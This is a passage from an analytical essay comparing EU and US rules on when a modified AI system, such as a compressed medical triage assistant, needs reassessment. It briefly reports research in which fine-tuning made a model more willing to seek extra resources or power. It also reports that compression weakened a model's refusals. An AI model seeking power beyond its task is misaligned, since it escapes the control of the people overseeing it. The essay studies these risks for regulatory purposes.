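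For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented in the initial assessment. The recital describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover a developer's one-time compression of a model. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes every change that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, which seems to include planned compression.

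As CERRE notes, this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider that wrote only that it may later compress the weights would have foreseen the change without limiting its effects. CERRE takes the view that changes to systems that keep learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If the same applies to compression, the provider would need to state in advance how much worse the compressed assistant may be, which is close to stating a drift threshold.

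These high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The triage assistant could fall under either date, because Annex III mentions emergency healthcare patient triage and the assistant may also be a medical device.

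Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital's 16-bit assistant from 2026 could therefore remain outside the Act. If someone compressed it to 4-bit weights in 2029, the first legal question would be whether the compression was a significant change of design.

### What guidance could add

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission announced guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026 and made proposals for their content. It suggests that a change should probably count as substantial if it adds functions that bring new or greater risks, or if it significantly alters the system's performance or properties such as bias and robustness. It also proposes listing examples of changes that are and are not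 substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. CERRE favours numerical thresholds "where feasible" but doesn't suggest any values.

CERRE also sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. Its examples for the model include fine-tuning and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), but not compression to fewer bits. Sorting by type can miss how much a change affects outcomes. In one of CERRE's own cases, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings menu to reweight the scores in a hiring tool and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Different people then get interviews even though no code or training data has changed. A measure of drift would detect this change in results.

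In another case, a hospital uses several AI systems in a chain. The first rates a patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The unchanged ward system now receives ratings with a different meaning and may miss patients who are getting worse, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

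A drift bound on the first system would limit this effect. If its ratings change for at most 1% of patients and everything else stays the same, the ward alarms can also change for at most 1% of patients, because the ward system treats an unchanged rating as it did before. But the recalibration was meant to change ratings, so the bound would probably be too large to be reassuring, and the hospital would have to test the ward system again.

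CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would limit the gradual decline described earlier, provided the check compares the system with the version originally assessed. CERRE does not say how to measure the accumulated change. It also recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime. That recommendation suits Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the members that gave the project support or input, but the periodic check would not.

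### Training compute as a trigger

Separate EU rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models that other companies adapt for their own products. According to Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models).

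The guidelines use computing power as a practical indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much compute that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

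Behaviour can change greatly below this limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, this took about 7 · 10²³ operations, which puts the limit at about 2.4 · 10²³. Kaplan fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 medical answers. Even if each answer had 500 tokens and the training went through them three times, this would have taken only about 4 · 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/500,000 of the limit. Yet training on harmful answers made the model far less likely to decline extra resources or power.

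Compressing the triage assistant needs little or no training, and adding a new system prompt or tool needs none, so a hospital that made any of these changes would not become the provider of a new model. The criterion determines who is responsible for documentation, and compute is easier to count than changes in capability. A limit low enough to cover Kaplan's fine-tuning would also make thousands of small companies model providers. But a certifier cannot tell from the compute figure whether the old test results still hold.

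### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The EU rule that most resembles a drift bound is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few models with systemic risk, and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

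Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. In outline, there are three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
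3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

The reference must be an earlier model already shown to comply with the Code, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The same entry states that the status exempts the developer from having independent outside evaluators test the new model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

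As with a drift bound, old evidence still applies because the new model is close to one that has already passed. But the second condition compares scores, and two models with equal scores can answer very differently. It also treats a higher score as the warning sign. That makes sense for biological weapons, where a more capable model can do more damage. A less capable model can be more dangerous in other ways, such as when compression has weakened its refusals, as in Kadadekar's tests.

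The third condition should catch such a loss of refusals, but only if the developer knows about it, which requires measuring refusals after compressing the model. The Code does call for a safety margin to allow for missing information and measurement error, but doesn't specify its size.

The phrase "negligible margin of error" could make it easier to pass with a small sample, as difference tests do. If two models' results differ on 14% of a benchmark's 200 questions, one model can score 5 points higher by chance alone. A developer that treats any difference within the noise as negligible would then pass a real gain of that size in dangerous capability. The developer makes this judgement itself, and if it finds the difference negligible, it no longer has to use outside evaluators, who might have disagreed.

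### Change plans agreed in advance in the United States

US regulators let the maker of a medical device get future changes approved together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

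A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which first set out the idea, gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without lowering its sensitivity. If a retrained version achieves this under the agreed test methods, the maker records the change and releases the version. If the maker finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, the FDA has to review the claim, however well the software performs, because the plan didn't include it.

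For the triage assistant, an invented plan could look like this:

1. **Modification:** the maker may compress the weights to as few as 4 bits. The system prompt, the tools and the intended patients stay the same.
2. **Test:** after finishing the compressed version, the maker draws 30,000 new conversations at random and runs both versions on them. Clinicians read every conversation in which the advice became less urgent.
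3. **Acceptance:** the clinicians find no newly missed emergency, and needless hospital visits rise by at most 2% of conversations.
4. **Impact:** the maker explains which patients compression might harm most, such as children, and tests them separately.

If the version passes, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that compression adds at most 1 missed emergency per 10,000 conversations. If advice became less urgent as rarely as in the earlier example, the clinicians would need to read only about six conversations. If the version fails, the maker can't loosen the criterion and release it anyway, because the FDA approved the plan with the stricter one.

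The FDA sets no general limit for such plans, so the protection depends on the numbers the maker proposes and the reviewers accept. Suppose the plan required testing only 1,000 conversations. A compressed version that missed 2 emergencies in 10,000, twice as many as the original, would show no new misses about 90% of the time.

Many devices reach the US market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Since 2022, US law has allowed this comparison only with the version that existed before any planned changes. This limits gradual decline from one device to the next, because a company can't use a device that has become slightly worse under its plan as the reference for a new one.

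### The compressed triage assistant under each rule

The rules respond to very different facts about the same compression.

| Rule | What triggers new duties | What is compared | Number for behaviour | Effect on the compressed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | Modified system with the requirements | None in the law | New assessment if accuracy falls out of compliance |
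| EU compute criterion | More than a third of the original's training compute | Compute of the two training runs | None | No new duties |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" status | Failure to meet the three conditions | New model with a reference model | Equal benchmark scores, margin undefined | Almost certainly irrelevant |
| US change control plan | Change outside the plan, or failure of its tests | Usually modified device with agreed criteria | Set by the maker, reviewed by the FDA | Release without a new submission if it passes |

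Suppose compression has doubled the miss rate and nobody knows it yet. The AI Act's definition covers this case, but the provider has to measure the miss rate to find out that it applies. The compute criterion doesn't address it, and the "similarly safe" status doesn't concern missed emergencies. Only the US plan makes a specific test a condition of release. Without a plan, the maker has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and submit the device again if so.

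The result is different if the compressed assistant behaves exactly like the original but moves from the hospital network to patients' phones. A test on hospital records would show no drift. Under the US plan above, the new patients are outside the agreed purpose, so the maker can't rely on the plan. The answer under the AI Act is unclear. CERRE finds no settled rule for a purpose that expands within a single listed use. The legal concept of intended purpose can therefore cover a change in input distribution that a drift test on the old inputs would miss.

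### A proposal to fill in the missing number

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that AI laws demand acceptable risk without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to check it. They propose a two-stage process modelled on aviation, where a catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to prove statistically that the system stays within that rate. After a material update, the developer would have to prove this again for the new version, using the same rate and range of inputs.

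Unlike a drift bound, this test doesn't involve the original system, so testers don't need to keep it running. Small losses can't accumulate over successive versions, because every version faces the same limit. The first stage also addresses a gap in current rules. In the EU, the provider of the triage assistant currently chooses its accuracy level, and under a US plan the maker proposes it. An authority that had to publish "1 missed emergency in 10,000" would have to defend the figure before any developer had results to protect.

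The second stage is much less convincing. It uses RoMA, which makes many copies of one input, each with a small random change, such as noise added to an image. For each copy, RoMA records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

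Because of that margin, certifying a low failure rate takes a very large number of inputs. To reduce the margin to 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, gRoMA needs about 150 million inputs, even if it estimates the failure rate at zero. Counting failures directly gives the same bound after 30,000 inputs with no failures. In a case study of a car's emergency braking system, Levy and Perl adopt the aviation limit of one in a billion and note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. At the 99% confidence they mention, that size is about 2 · 10¹⁸ images. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

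Levy and Perl cite evidence that RoMA's estimates for small aircraft-collision networks came within 1 percentage point of exact results, in under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. That is impressive for an estimate of general robustness, but an error of 1 point is 100 cases in 10,000. When language models are given input with random typing errors, their confidence values often don't follow a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then fails. In one check the estimates were still within 0.17 points of the true value, but an error of 0.17 points would be 17 times the triage assistant's permitted miss rate.

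When the distribution isn't normal, one proposed remedy is to redefine the range of inputs, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. This makes the statistical method valid again, but the certificate would no longer cover typing errors, which patients with chest pain do make.

The method also starts only from inputs the system handles correctly, so it measures how easily small disturbances turn right answers into wrong ones. A triage assistant that always misses a particular kind of heart attack would not score lower for it, because the calculation excludes those patients. To measure the miss rate, an authority could keep the first stage and replace the second with a count of missed emergencies in randomly drawn conversations. This count requires no assumption about the shape of a distribution, but the clinicians would again have to spend 1,500 hours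 on each new version.
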